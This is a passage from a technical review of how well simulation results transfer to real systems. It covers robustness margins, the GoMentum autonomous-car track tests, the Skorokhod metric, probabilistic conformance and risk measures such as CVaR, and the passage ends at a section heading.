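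A later treatment of temporal logic, by Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, approaches the problem from the opposite direction. They start from a controller designed on a known model and ask how large a disturbance it can tolerate before it might violate its specification. They work with linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events without measuring signals or clock time, and treat four types of requirement in detail:

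- safety: stay in a given set;
- reachability: get to a given set;
- persistence: eventually enter a set and remain there;
- recurrence: keep returning to a set for ever.

The method divides the state space into finitely many cells and computes, for each cell and input, which cells the model could be in at the next step. For safety, the design algorithm starts with all the safe cells and repeatedly removes any cell from which no input keeps every possible next cell inside the set, until nothing changes. The robustness margin for a cell and an input is the largest radius by which the possible next states could spread and still land inside the sets that the algorithm relied on.

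The margin depends on those particular sets, so it reflects the specification. Ait Si and colleagues prove that it exceeds an earlier margin that had to preserve the whole relation between the model and its cells. Several richer fragments of the logic reduce to the same four types once the engineer adds a small automaton that tracks progress through the formula.

SPEC measures how much clearance the mismatch requires, using runs on the system rather than its equations. Ait Si and colleagues compute these margins, which give the mismatch a controller can tolerate, from the model's equations without any runs. To apply their result to a real robot, an engineer would still have to show that the robot's next state never differs from the model's prediction by more than the margin for that cell and input.

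## An autonomous car in simulation and on a test track

In every test of SPEC described so far, the "system" was itself a simulation. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a real car. They searched a simulator for situations in which the car came too close to a pedestrian, then re-created some of them on a test track with the same driving software. They also published the robustness of every run, so one can calculate the safety margin a real car would have needed.

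### A hesitant pedestrian at a right turn

The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California, a closed site with 19 miles of road and 48 intersections. The team drove around part of the site collecting laser scans and photographs, then made a digital copy of that part by turning the scans into a 3D surface and covering the surface with the photographs. They loaded the copy into the LGSVL simulator, which supplies the driving software with synthetic camera and laser data. The driving software was Apollo 3.5, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. The car was a Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner, three cameras and a GPS unit accurate to about 2 cm.

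In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road. The pedestrian starts walking between 7 and 15 seconds after the car starts moving, walks 4 to 7 m at 1 m/s, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and then walks on. The team wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, which draws the starting delay, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation uniformly from their ranges.

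The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart at all times. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, and its sides are 0.95 m from it. The robustness of a run is the smallest centre-to-centre distance during the run, minus 2.5 m. VerifAI, a toolkit that runs simulations and checks them against a specification, ran 1,294 tests, and 2 per cent of them violated the specification. The failures followed no simple rule in the three numbers, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them.

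The team used plots of these results to choose seven tests for the track. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed, but similar tests had failed, so a small error in the pedestrian's timing might make them fail too. S1 and S2 had passed, as had similar tests. The team left out another group of simulated failures, which had long start delays, because they were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

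On the track, the pedestrian was a jointed dummy on a platform that a motor pulled across the road. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half a day doing about 25 runs.

### How well the verdicts carried over

| Test | Robustness in simulation (m) | Robustness of each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
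|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 | 0 of 2 |

The simulator helped the team find dangerous tests. The team ran the two tests that failed in simulation a total of eight times on the track. Five of these runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The five tests that passed in simulation were run a total of 15 times, and 14 of those runs were safe. If the simulated results were unrelated to the track results and the runs were independent, the six unsafe runs would be split this unevenly less than 1 per cent of the time.

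It is much harder to conclude from a pass in simulation that a test is safe. At 95 per cent confidence, one failure in 15 independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28 per cent. At that rate, 15 runs would produce one failure or none about 5 per cent of the time. These runs were also not fully independent, since they repeated only five tests with one car.

Even a low rate of track failures among tests that passed in simulation matters, because nearly all tests pass in simulation. If an engineer picked tests for the track at random from the 1,294, about 2 per cent would have failed in simulation. At the observed rate of five unsafe runs in eight, these would account for 1.25 unsafe runs per hundred track tests. The other 98 per cent, at a rate of one in 15, would account for 6.5. Most failures on the track would therefore come from tests that had passed in simulation.

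One in 15 probably overestimates the failure rate of a typical passing test, because ten of those 15 runs used tests the team had chosen for being close to failures. But the rate among passing tests would have to be below about 1.3 per cent for the simulated failures to account for most of the real ones. Showing that would take about 230 runs without a failure, or 38 to 58 hours of driving at 10 to 15 minutes per run.

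The robustness values also rank the unsafe runs badly. The smallest distance was 2.06 m in F1 run 1, which ended in the collision, but only 1.58 m in F2 run 3, where the car did not hit the dummy. The dummy must have been to the side, since a point 1.58 m straight ahead of the centre is inside the car. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to measure the distance between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian instead.

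### Why the car failed

The team replayed the track data in Dreamview, a tool that displays what Apollo detects, predicts and plans, and proposed a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In four of them, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In F2 run 1, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it treated driving forward as safe. In F1 run 1, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The car braked at first, then crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and hit it.

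Five of the six proposed causes lie in planning or prediction, and Apollo ran the same planning and prediction code in the simulator and on the road. This may be why the simulated failures carried over as often as they did, despite the simulator's imperfect images and physics. A fault in detecting the pedestrian depends much more on whether the synthetic sensor data resemble the real data.

The failure rates also come from old software. Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019 and was the newest version that the team's hardware could run. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Baidu had reached version 7.0 by December 2021. The GoMentum results are therefore weak evidence of how safely a current car would handle the same crossing.

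### Repeated runs of the same test

In the five track runs of M2, the car's closest approach to the dummy ranged from 3.40 m to 14.38 m. That 10.98 m spread is larger than the difference between any track run and its simulation. A simulator that returns one trace per test could not have matched all five runs. The best single prediction, halfway between the extremes, would still have been off by 5.49 m in two of them.

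Some of this scatter came from the experiment itself, because a person started the dummy by hand and GPS errors could shift the car's starting position. To separate these errors from other causes, the team recovered the actual timings from several track runs and simulated each run five times with identical settings. The five simulations still differed from one another. The LGSVL simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from its link to the simulator, which does not synchronize the two.

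The new simulations also exposed some ordinary modelling errors. Apollo would not drive from the real starting position, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car then turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight uphill slope.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, does not count this kind of randomness as part of the reality gap, but notes that it complicates measuring the gap. It also complicates SPEC, which needs a single verdict for each test, because runs of the same test can disagree. M3, for example, failed once and passed twice. A cautious engineer can count a test as failing if any of its runs fails, but then the verdict depends on the number of runs, which was five for M2 and two for S2.

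Fremont and colleagues suggest using the variation between simulations when choosing tests. Tests that vary little between simulations are more likely to turn out the same way on the track as they did in simulation. Large variation may itself be a warning that the driving software reacts too strongly to small changes.

### Three margins from the same 23 runs

The following calculation of safety margins is new, but it uses only the robustness values that Fremont and colleagues published. It compares each track run with the original simulation of the same test. A test passes a margin if its simulated robustness is larger than that margin.

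| How the margin is set | Margin (m) | Run that determines it | Tests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robustness difference in either direction | 9.60 | M2 run 3 | none |
| Largest robustness gap where reality was worse | 3.91 | M3 run 1 | none |
| SPEC-style: highest simulated robustness of a test that passed in simulation and failed on the track | 3.35 | M3 run 1 | S2 |

In M2 run 3, the robustness was 2.28 m in simulation and 11.88 m on the track, so the 9.60 m error was on the safe side. If the margin ignores the direction of the error, this run counts as the worst in the data, and no test comes close to passing because the highest simulated robustness is only 3.45 m. The car was safer on the track than in simulation in 17 of the 23 runs, and its clearance over all runs averaged about 1.5 m more on the track.

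Counting only the runs that went worse in reality than in simulation reduces the margin to 3.91 m. This is the gap in M3 run 1, which had a robustness of 3.35 m in simulation and −0.56 m on the track. S2 still fails with this margin, although both of its track runs were safe. The SPEC-style margin is 0.56 m smaller, because SPEC doesn't measure how badly a run fails, so S2 passes with 0.10 m to spare.

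This margin still rejects four tests that passed in simulation, even though 12 of their 13 track runs were safe. It also depends on a single run, M3 run 1. Without that run, the SPEC-style margin would be zero and all five tests that passed in simulation would be approved. The largest harmful gap would fall to 2.66 m, measured in S1 run 1, and using it as the margin would let M3, S1 and S2 pass.

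None of these margins comes with a guarantee about new tests, because the team chose the seven tests by hand. Even if the 15 runs of passing tests had been independent random draws, one could only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 18 per cent of new cases would exceed the largest of the 15 values.

M3 also suggests that clearance in simulation isn't the only useful predictor. It had more simulated clearance than S1, but similar tests had failed in simulation, and M3 failed on the track while S1 did not. An engineer could account for this by giving each test the lowest robustness among similar tests. One failure isn't enough to show that this works better, but it would require only more simulations, which are easy to run.

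### The Skorokhod metric

Fremont and colleagues also compared whole trajectories using the Skorokhod metric, which allows for differences in timing as well as position. Mathematicians had already studied the metric when *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) turned it into a practical test of whether two systems behave alike. Deshmukh and colleagues objected that Girard's approximate bisimulation requires the full equations of both systems, which nobody has for many physical machines. Comparing positions at the same instant doesn't require those equations, but it can give a large distance between two traces that differ only by small, varying delays.

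The Skorokhod metric deals with delays by stretching and compressing the clock of one trace. A retiming r assigns to each time t in one trace a time r(t) in the other. It must be continuous and strictly increasing, so it can't skip anything or change the order of events, and it must match the whole of one trace to the whole of the other. For traces x and y, the distance is

D(x, y) = min over retimings r of max{ max over t of |r(t) − t|, max over t of ‖x(r(t)) − y(t)‖ }.

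The first term inside the braces is the largest change to the clock, and the second is the largest remaining difference in position. The distance is the larger of the two, minimized over all retimings. Strictly, the minimum is an infimum and the maxima are suprema.

Suppose two cars wait for a pedestrian, drive 40 m along the same street at 4 m/s and park, but one waits 5 seconds longer. At some moments the cars are 20 m apart, so their pointwise distance is 20. A retiming that shifts the clock by 4 seconds leaves a delay of 1 second, or 4 m at this speed. A larger shift would increase the time error and a smaller one would increase the position error, so the Skorokhod distance is 4.

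That answer counts an error of one second as equal to an error of one metre. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend first rescaling time and every state variable so that one unit of error is equally undesirable in each. In their aircraft example, a distance of 1 corresponds to either a delay of 0.5 seconds or a pitch error of 0.08 radians, the largest errors they would tolerate.

#### How it is computed

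The algorithm checks whether the distance is at most a given value δ, since a computer can't try every retiming. It joins the recorded points of each trace with straight lines. For traces with m and m′ segments and n variables, the check takes time proportional to m × m′ × n. A binary search over δ, with the pointwise distance as the initial upper limit, then finds the smallest value that passes.

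Deshmukh and colleagues made this faster by matching each segment only to those within W positions of it in the other trace. The checking time is then proportional to (m + m′) × n × W, and the program can process the traces as they arrive. The restriction excludes some retimings, so it can only make the reported distance too large, which is safe when the distance is used as a margin. If the straight lines differ from the true signals by at most a known error, the engineer adds twice that error to the distance.

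#### What a small distance guarantees

The metric's main attraction is a transfer theorem. If one trace satisfies a temporal-logic formula and another trace is less than δ away, the second satisfies a relaxed version of the same formula. The relaxation affects the numbers in the formula and nothing else:

- A limit on a signal loosens by the most that the signal can change when each of its variables changes by δ. "The speed stays below 10" becomes "the speed stays below 10 + δ".
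- A limit on the time between two events loosens by 2δ. "The car stops within 3 seconds of the warning" becomes "within 3 + 2δ seconds", because the warning can come δ earlier and the stop δ later.

Retiming never swaps two moments, so events keep their order. The theorem covers all of STL, as well as formulas that record the time of an event and refer to it later. An engineer can guarantee the original requirement on the real system by tightening it in simulation as before, with an added allowance for time.

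The theorem applies to a pair of traces, but a claim about two systems has to hold for every input. Deshmukh and colleagues use an optimisation algorithm to search for the input that gives the largest distance. It runs both systems, measures the distance and then chooses a new input. The largest distance it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so the search can show that two systems differ but can't prove that they are close.

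#### Benchmark results

All of their experiments compare one model with another. The simplest compares models of two water tanks that share an inlet pipe, with and without a delay in switching the pipe. Over 64 simulations, widening the window from 20 to 100 segments lowered the average distance from 8.58 to 7.72 and raised the computing time from 0.8 to 3.8 seconds per pair. With the widest window, the Skorokhod distance was up to 38 per cent smaller than the pointwise distance.

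In the aircraft example, the researchers compared a continuous pitch controller with a digital version that reads its sensors at fixed intervals. The distance was 0.012 for readings every 0.01 seconds, 0.11 for every 0.1 seconds and 0.39 for every 0.3 seconds. At 0.5 seconds it rose to 1.51, above the tolerance of 1. These results can help an engineer decide how slow a processor the aircraft can use.

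Another test compared two versions of a petrol engine's speed controller that differed only in the method of numerical integration. After 296 simulations, the search found an input for which the distance between them was 1.04, just over the limit of 1.

Like Qin and colleagues, Deshmukh and colleagues object to comparing systems by their specifications alone. Two models of a controller for a petrol engine's air-fuel mix met the same requirements on overshoot and settling time, yet the search found inputs on which their outputs differed. The largest distance it found was 0.31, less than a third of the error the researchers had called tolerable, so an engineer has little reason to worry about the difference.

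### Trajectory distances at GoMentum

The GoMentum team had accurate GPS records for four track runs. They measured the distance from each run to its five new simulations, and the distances among those simulations. Besides the Skorokhod metric, they used dynamic time warping (DTW), which also matches the points of two trajectories in order but averages the differences instead of taking the largest. If two trajectories differ by 1 m at only one of many points, the Skorokhod distance is 1 and the DTW distance is close to zero. If they differ by 1 m everywhere, both distances are 1.

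| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, among simulations | DTW, track to simulation | DTW, among simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3 run 3" | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1 run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1 run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

(The paper prints the label "S3 run 3", which matches none of the seven tests.) By DTW, the real and simulated cars were typically about 1 unit apart, while at the worst moment they were 5 to 11 units apart. The average of 1 explains why the plotted paths look similar, but it can't support a safety guarantee, because a collision takes only a moment and may barely change the average.

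The Skorokhod distances could support a guarantee in principle, but they are too large to give a useful one. Suppose, generously, that a Skorokhod distance of 5.05 changes the gap between car and pedestrian by at most 5.05 m. If the simulated car always stays more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, the theorem guarantees only that the real car stays more than −2.55 m away, which is always true because the gap cannot be negative. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was realistic enough to produce similar runs but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

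These distances should not be added to the table of margins. Fremont and colleagues combined metres and seconds without rescaling them, so a value of 5 could mean that the car was 5 m off its path, 5 seconds late or both. In the example of the two waiting cars, a distance of 4 came entirely from one driver waiting longer. The distances also describe only the car's movement, not the pedestrian's. Each is an average over five new simulations with corrected timings, whereas the robustness gaps compare the track with the original simulations.

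Subject to that caution, the run with the collision, F1 run 1, shows how the two measures can differ. It has by far the largest Skorokhod distance, 10.88, but its robustness on the track was only 0.17 m below that of the original simulation. The real and simulated cars moved quite differently but came almost equally close to the pedestrian. Judged by trajectory distance, this would be the simulator's worst result of the four, even though it correctly predicted that the test was unsafe.

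### A newer comparison on a smaller car

Practitioners at several companies studied for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported that evidence from simulation does not always carry over to the vehicles they deploy. They named lighting, shadows and reflections among the effects that are hard to simulate. Few published studies compare verdicts from simulation and reality. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 34 report a safety outcome such as collisions, and eight report pass/fail or disengagement rates. The reviewers call for paired runs that count all cases of false confidence, where a test passes in simulation but fails in reality, and of false alarms, where the reverse happens.

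One experiment provides such counts, though for a small model car on indoor courses. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images. The other used separate modules to detect obstacles by lidar (laser ranging), plan a path and follow it. Both had to stay on the road and avoid obstacles on an easy course, a hard course and a course in an unfamiliar room.

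The researchers also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real course while a computer inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. They compared trajectories using the Fréchet distance, which is the Skorokhod distance without the penalty for differences in timing.

| System and course | Failures, real car | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality | Fréchet distance, simulation to real (m) |
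|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.53 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3.25 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3.73 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.31 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1.37 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.37 |

Simulation predicted real results far less accurately here than at GoMentum. It was wrong about every combination of system and course in which any run failed, simulated or real. Where all the simulated runs passed, 7 of 24 real runs failed, compared with 1 of 15 at GoMentum. None of the 5 real runs failed where all the simulated runs did, compared with 5 of 8 at GoMentum.

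In this experiment, the Fréchet distance is at most 0.53 m where the verdicts agree and at least 1.37 m where they disagree, so it does separate the two groups. This is partly circular, since a car that leaves the road also leaves the path of the car that stayed on it. The distance also doesn't show which kind of error occurred. The two largest values are almost equal, but one belongs to a false alarm and the other to false confidence.

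To find the cause on the hard course, the researchers gave the lidar system the exact positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer had to detect them. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated one did, and the distance between their paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The fault had not appeared in simulation because sensing there was perfect. The camera system, which had learned to drive from real images of the first room, passed in the simulated copy of the new room. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this was because the simulator did not reproduce the visual changes that disrupted the system in the real room.

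The simulator's physics was also poor, but this mattered much less. At the same throttle settings, the real car travelled 2.87 m and the simulated car went 0.87 m further. The simulated car's left turns were also 45 per cent too tight. These errors are large for a car with no feedback, but when the lidar system had the obstacles' positions, its controller kept correcting the car's course, and both the simulated and real cars avoided the obstacles every time.

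Mixed reality matched the real failure count in all six cases because it kept the real sensors and surroundings. Hitting a virtual obstacle also doesn't damage the car. But every run needs the physical car and takes as long as a real one, so mixed reality can't supply the thousands of inexpensive runs that make simulation attractive.

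## From simulated risk to a bound on real risk

Most of the methods so far compare one simulated trace with one real trace. That works poorly when a system behaves differently each time it runs, as the car at GoMentum did, because the measured gap depends on which run is used. Measuring the worst case doesn't help either if the noise is Gaussian, because errors of any size are possible and the maximum distance is infinite. An engineer can instead compare how often the two systems satisfy the specification, how far apart paired runs usually are, or how bad the worst runs are on average.

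### Comparing pass rates

In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021) call two systems conformant if, for every formula in a chosen set, the probabilities of satisfying it differ by less than a tolerance c. If a simulator and the real system are conformant with c = 0.05, and 99 per cent of simulated runs satisfy a formula in the set, then more than 94 per cent of real runs do. Their best-known example of non-conformance is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the same cars controlled their emissions differently in laboratory tests and on the road.

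The set usually comes from one formula with an adjustable number, such as "reach the working region within τ seconds" for every τ. These infinitely many formulas can't be tested one by one, but a run that arrives within 3 seconds has also arrived within 4, so the pass rate never falls as τ increases. The pass rate as a function of τ is the cumulative distribution of the arrival time. The two systems conform if their distributions differ by less than c at every τ.

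The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classic of statistics, uses the same vertical gap to check whether two distributions are identical. Wang and colleagues adapt it to check whether they are within c of each other:

1. Run each system a few times and plot the fraction of runs that had arrived by each moment.
2. Measure λ, the largest vertical gap between the two plots.
3. With n runs of one system and m of the other, compute x = |λ − c| × √(nm/(n + m)). The confidence is about 1 − 2exp(−2x²).
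4. If the confidence is too low, add more runs and repeat. Otherwise, report conformance if λ is below c and non-conformance if it is above.

The number of runs grows with 1/(λ − c)², so clear cases need few runs and close ones need many. The stated confidence is somewhat too high. The formula in step 3 assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, but this procedure recalculates the confidence after every batch and stops as soon as it is high enough. The formula is also a large-sample approximation, and some of the verdicts below are based on eight runs.

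| Comparison | λ | Runs | Result for c from 0.05 to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota powertrain, detailed and simplified models | 1.00 | 8 to 39 | never conform |
| Lane keeping, network with 30 neurons per layer | 0.98 to 1.00 | 8 to 43 | never conform |
| Lane keeping, network with 45 neurons per layer | 0.35 to 0.42 | 73 to about 10,000 | conform only at 0.40 |
| Solar array on a power grid, detailed and averaged models | 0.94 to 1.00 | 8 to 39 | never conform |

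The powertrain formula concerns how soon the engine's air-fuel ratio settles into its working range. Settling took longer in the detailed model. The power-grid formula limits how far the voltage deviates when sunlight and temperature change. In both cases, engineers had treated the simpler model as a fair substitute for the detailed one.

A λ of 1 means only that every sampled run of one system arrived before any run of the other. If one engine always took 0.500 seconds and the other always 0.501, λ would be 1, but an engineer with a fixed deadline of 2 seconds could treat the two engines as the same.

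In the lane-keeping study, neural networks imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The formula concerns how soon the car gets close to the lane centre. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large enough network can replace the original controller. The evidence is weak, because the 45-neuron network passed only at a tolerance of 0.40. At some deadline, the share of runs that had settled differed by about 36 percentage points between this network and the original. Networks with 60 and 300 neurons per layer did about the same.

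### Comparing paired runs

In the definition of Qin and colleagues, two random systems conform if paired traces stay within a distance d of each other with probability at least 1 − ε. The engineer can estimate d with the conformal rule given earlier. Their transfer theorem then turns a statement about the simulation into one about the real system. Suppose that

- the simulated robustness is at least r with probability at least 1 − ε₁, and
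- the distance between paired traces is at most d with probability at least 1 − ε₂.

Then the real robustness is at least r − d with probability at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂.

The proof bounds how often this can fail. The simulated robustness is below r in at most a fraction ε₁ of runs, and the distance is above d in at most a fraction ε₂, so at least one of these happens in at most a fraction ε₁ + ε₂ of runs. In every other run, the simulated robustness is at least r and, by the inequality proved earlier, the real robustness differs from it by at most d.

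Suppose the simulated robot keeps at least 0.5 m from the crate in 98 per cent of runs, and the real robot stays within 0.3 m of its simulated path in 97 per cent. The real robot then keeps at least 0.2 m from the crate in at least 95 per cent of runs. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the figure would be 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.06 per cent, so adding the failure rates of 2 and 3 per cent makes the bound only slightly looser. The theorem is cautious because it subtracts the full 0.3 m, as if every error were towards the crate.

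Qin and colleagues tried several violation levels for the two versions of the Dubins car described earlier. The results here are for 3,000 calibration runs, with the first car's robustness allowed to fall short in 5 per cent of runs.

| Allowed violations of the distance bound | First car's robustness | Distance | Transferred bound for the second car | Bound from the second car's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
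| 20% | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 (probability 75%) | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.36 (85%) | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.71 | −0.41 (90%) | 0.11 |

Allowing four times as many violations reduces the distance only from 0.71 to 0.60. The two controllers steer differently in ordinary runs, not just in a few unlucky ones, so accepting a weaker probability tightens the bound only slightly. The Skorokhod metric, which tolerates small delays, lowers the distance only to 0.66.

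For inputs that an adversary might choose, the researchers divided the starting positions into 25 cells and ran 650 trials in each. The largest distance was 0.76, and they raised this to a bound of 0.82 to allow for positions between grid points. More than 99.9 per cent of fresh test runs stayed within the bound, against a target of 90 per cent. Their theorem is stated for all inputs at once, but the proof establishes the probability only for each input separately. The proven guarantee therefore covers an adversary who chooses before the noise occurs, but not one who can react to it.

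Three larger studies also compared pairs of simulated controllers. Two versions of an F-16's controls had to keep the aircraft above 1,000 feet, two learned controllers had to keep a car in its lane in the CARLA driving simulator, and two spacecraft controllers had to dock the craft from within a narrow cone. The distance bounds, calibrated at 95 per cent, held in 96 to 98 per cent of test runs.

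A valid bound can still be useless, as the driving study shows. The car had to stay within 2.25 m of the lane centre, and the distance bound was 1.88 m, so an engineer could approve the second controller only if the first stayed within 0.37 m of the centre. But the car started at a uniformly random position within 1 m of the centre, so 63 per cent of runs started outside that limit.

The theorem is most useful to a team that has already run a large number of simulations to check many requirements on one version of a system. The team can then extend all those results to a new version with a modest number of paired runs.

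### Which runs belong together

A simulation and a real system can have equal pass rates and still behave very differently. Suppose the simulated robot hits the crate in 5 per cent of runs, always when it starts on the left, and the real robot also hits it in 5 per cent, but always when it starts on the right. The two conform perfectly under the pass-rate definition, but an engineer who ruled out every starting position that failed in simulation would prevent none of the real collisions. Qin and colleagues object to the definition for this kind of reason. Wang and colleagues accept that conforming systems may behave very differently in other respects, because they meant only to compare the listed formulas.

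Paired distance has the opposite defect, because it can be large even between two copies of the same system. Qin and colleagues give an example in one of their proofs, where two systems each produce a single number, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and a. The probability that the numbers are within d of each other is 2d/a − d²/a², which is 0.19 for a = 10 and d = 1. So 81 per cent of pairs are more than 1 apart, although every formula has the same probability of holding on both systems and either system could replace the other with no change in risk.

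They use this example to argue against divergences, which measure the difference between two distributions and are zero here. It seems to me at least as strong an argument against paired distance.

 

The other half of the paper's argument is stronger. If one system always produces 0 and the other always produces 0.001, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure, is infinite, though no engineer would care about the difference. Comparing pass rates at every deadline has the same fault: when the two engines arrive a millisecond apart, a deadline between their arrival times passes one and fails the other.

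Paired distance also depends on how the engineer forms the pairs. Two copies of a simulator with the same random seed give a distance of zero, but with different seeds the distance may be large. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that an engineer can match every random influence between two simulators, but not necessarily between a simulator and a real machine. A team can put the robot in the simulated starting position and send it the same commands, but can't reproduce a simulated gust of wind.

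Poor pairing increases d, which makes the bound looser but not wrong. The transfer theorem holds for any pairing because its conclusion is only about the real runs.

### The average of the worst runs

A pass rate gives the same weight to a robot that grazes the crate and one that hits it squarely. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead define a system's risk from the distribution of its robustness. The cost Z of a run is minus its robustness, so a positive cost means a failure. They concentrate on two measures of the expensive end of the distribution:

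- Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost z such that at least a fraction α of runs cost z or less.
- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α of runs. In general, CVaR(Z) = min over z of { z + E[max(Z − z, 0)] / (1 − α) }, where E is the expected value.

Suppose ten equally likely runs have robustness 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.7 m. At level 0.8, VaR is the eighth-lowest cost, −0.4 m, which suggests a comfortable margin. CVaR is the average of the two highest costs, −0.1 and 0.7 m, which is 0.3 m. If the last run had ended twice as deep in the crate, VaR would stay at −0.4 m, but CVaR would rise to 0.65 m.

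VaR is never larger than CVaR. A negative CVaR at level 0.95 therefore guarantees that at least 95 per cent of runs pass, but the reverse doesn't hold. Lindemann and colleagues used the two measures to pick the least risky of four neural-network lane-keeping controllers in CARLA.

### Adding the risk of the gap

Cleaveland and colleagues use these measures to bound the risk of a real system by the risk of its model. In the simplest case, the distance between paired real and simulated traces never exceeds a constant Δ. The loss on each real run is then at most Δ greater than the loss on its simulated counterpart, so the real system's VaR and CVaR exceed the model's by at most Δ.

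If the system has the same equations as the model and differs only in its noise, an engineer can calculate Δ without any real runs by using Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each part of the control loop can amplify an error. The resulting bound usually grows very fast because the accumulated error is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 1.1 and a new error of 1 mm per step, the bound reaches 138 m after 100 steps. It stays below a fixed limit if the controller keeps the effect of disturbances from building up, but the engineer first has to prove that the controller does this.

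When the gap varies from run to run, the derivation starts from an identity. For each pair,

real cost = simulated cost + robustness gap,

by the definition of the gap. A risk measure R is subadditive if R(A + B) ≤ R(A) + R(B) for any two costs A and B. For such a measure,

R(real cost) ≤ R(simulated cost) + R(robustness gap).

The robustness gap is never larger than the distance between the traces, so replacing R(robustness gap) with R(distance) on the right-hand side gives a valid but looser bound. Cleaveland et al. and Qin et al. both prove the version with distance.

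CVaR is subadditive, but VaR in general is not, so the bound can fail for VaR. Suppose a simulated robot keeps 0.5 m from the crate in 96 per cent of runs and ends 0.5 m inside it in the other 4 per cent. The real robot matches the simulation except in a different 4 per cent of runs, where it does 1 m worse and also ends 0.5 m inside the crate.

| Measure at level 0.95 | Simulated cost | Gap | Sum | Real cost |
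|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Adding the VaRs suggests that the real robot keeps at least 0.5 m clear in 95 per cent of runs, but it crashes in 8 per cent. VaR at this level does not reflect the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, so each VaR misses its own 4 per cent, even though the combined 8 per cent is above that threshold.

Qin and colleagues state that VaR and CVaR are both subadditive, but VaR is not. Cleaveland and colleagues correctly say in an appendix that VaR lacks this property, but still apply the theorem to VaR in their experiments. The mistake is easy to fix with the transfer theorem for paired runs, which shows that the sum of two VaRs at level 0.95 is a valid bound on the real VaR at level 0.90. In the example, the real robot therefore keeps 0.5 m clear in at least 90 per cent of runs.

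The bound for CVaR held in all four studies by Qin and colleagues. The Dubins car figures are for the 5 per cent level, and the others are for the 1 per cent level.

| Study | CVaR of first system's cost | CVaR of distance | Bound for second system | Measured for second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | −0.27 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | −62.3 | 200.3 | 138.0 | −62.3 |
| Car in CARLA | −0.31 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
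| Spacecraft | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The F-16 is the clearest case of unnecessary margin. The two versions of the aircraft have the same risk to one decimal place, but allowing for the distance between their traces makes a comfortable pass look like a failure. In the driving study, some of the caution was necessary, because the second controller left the lane in its worst runs.

### A model racing car and an underwater vehicle

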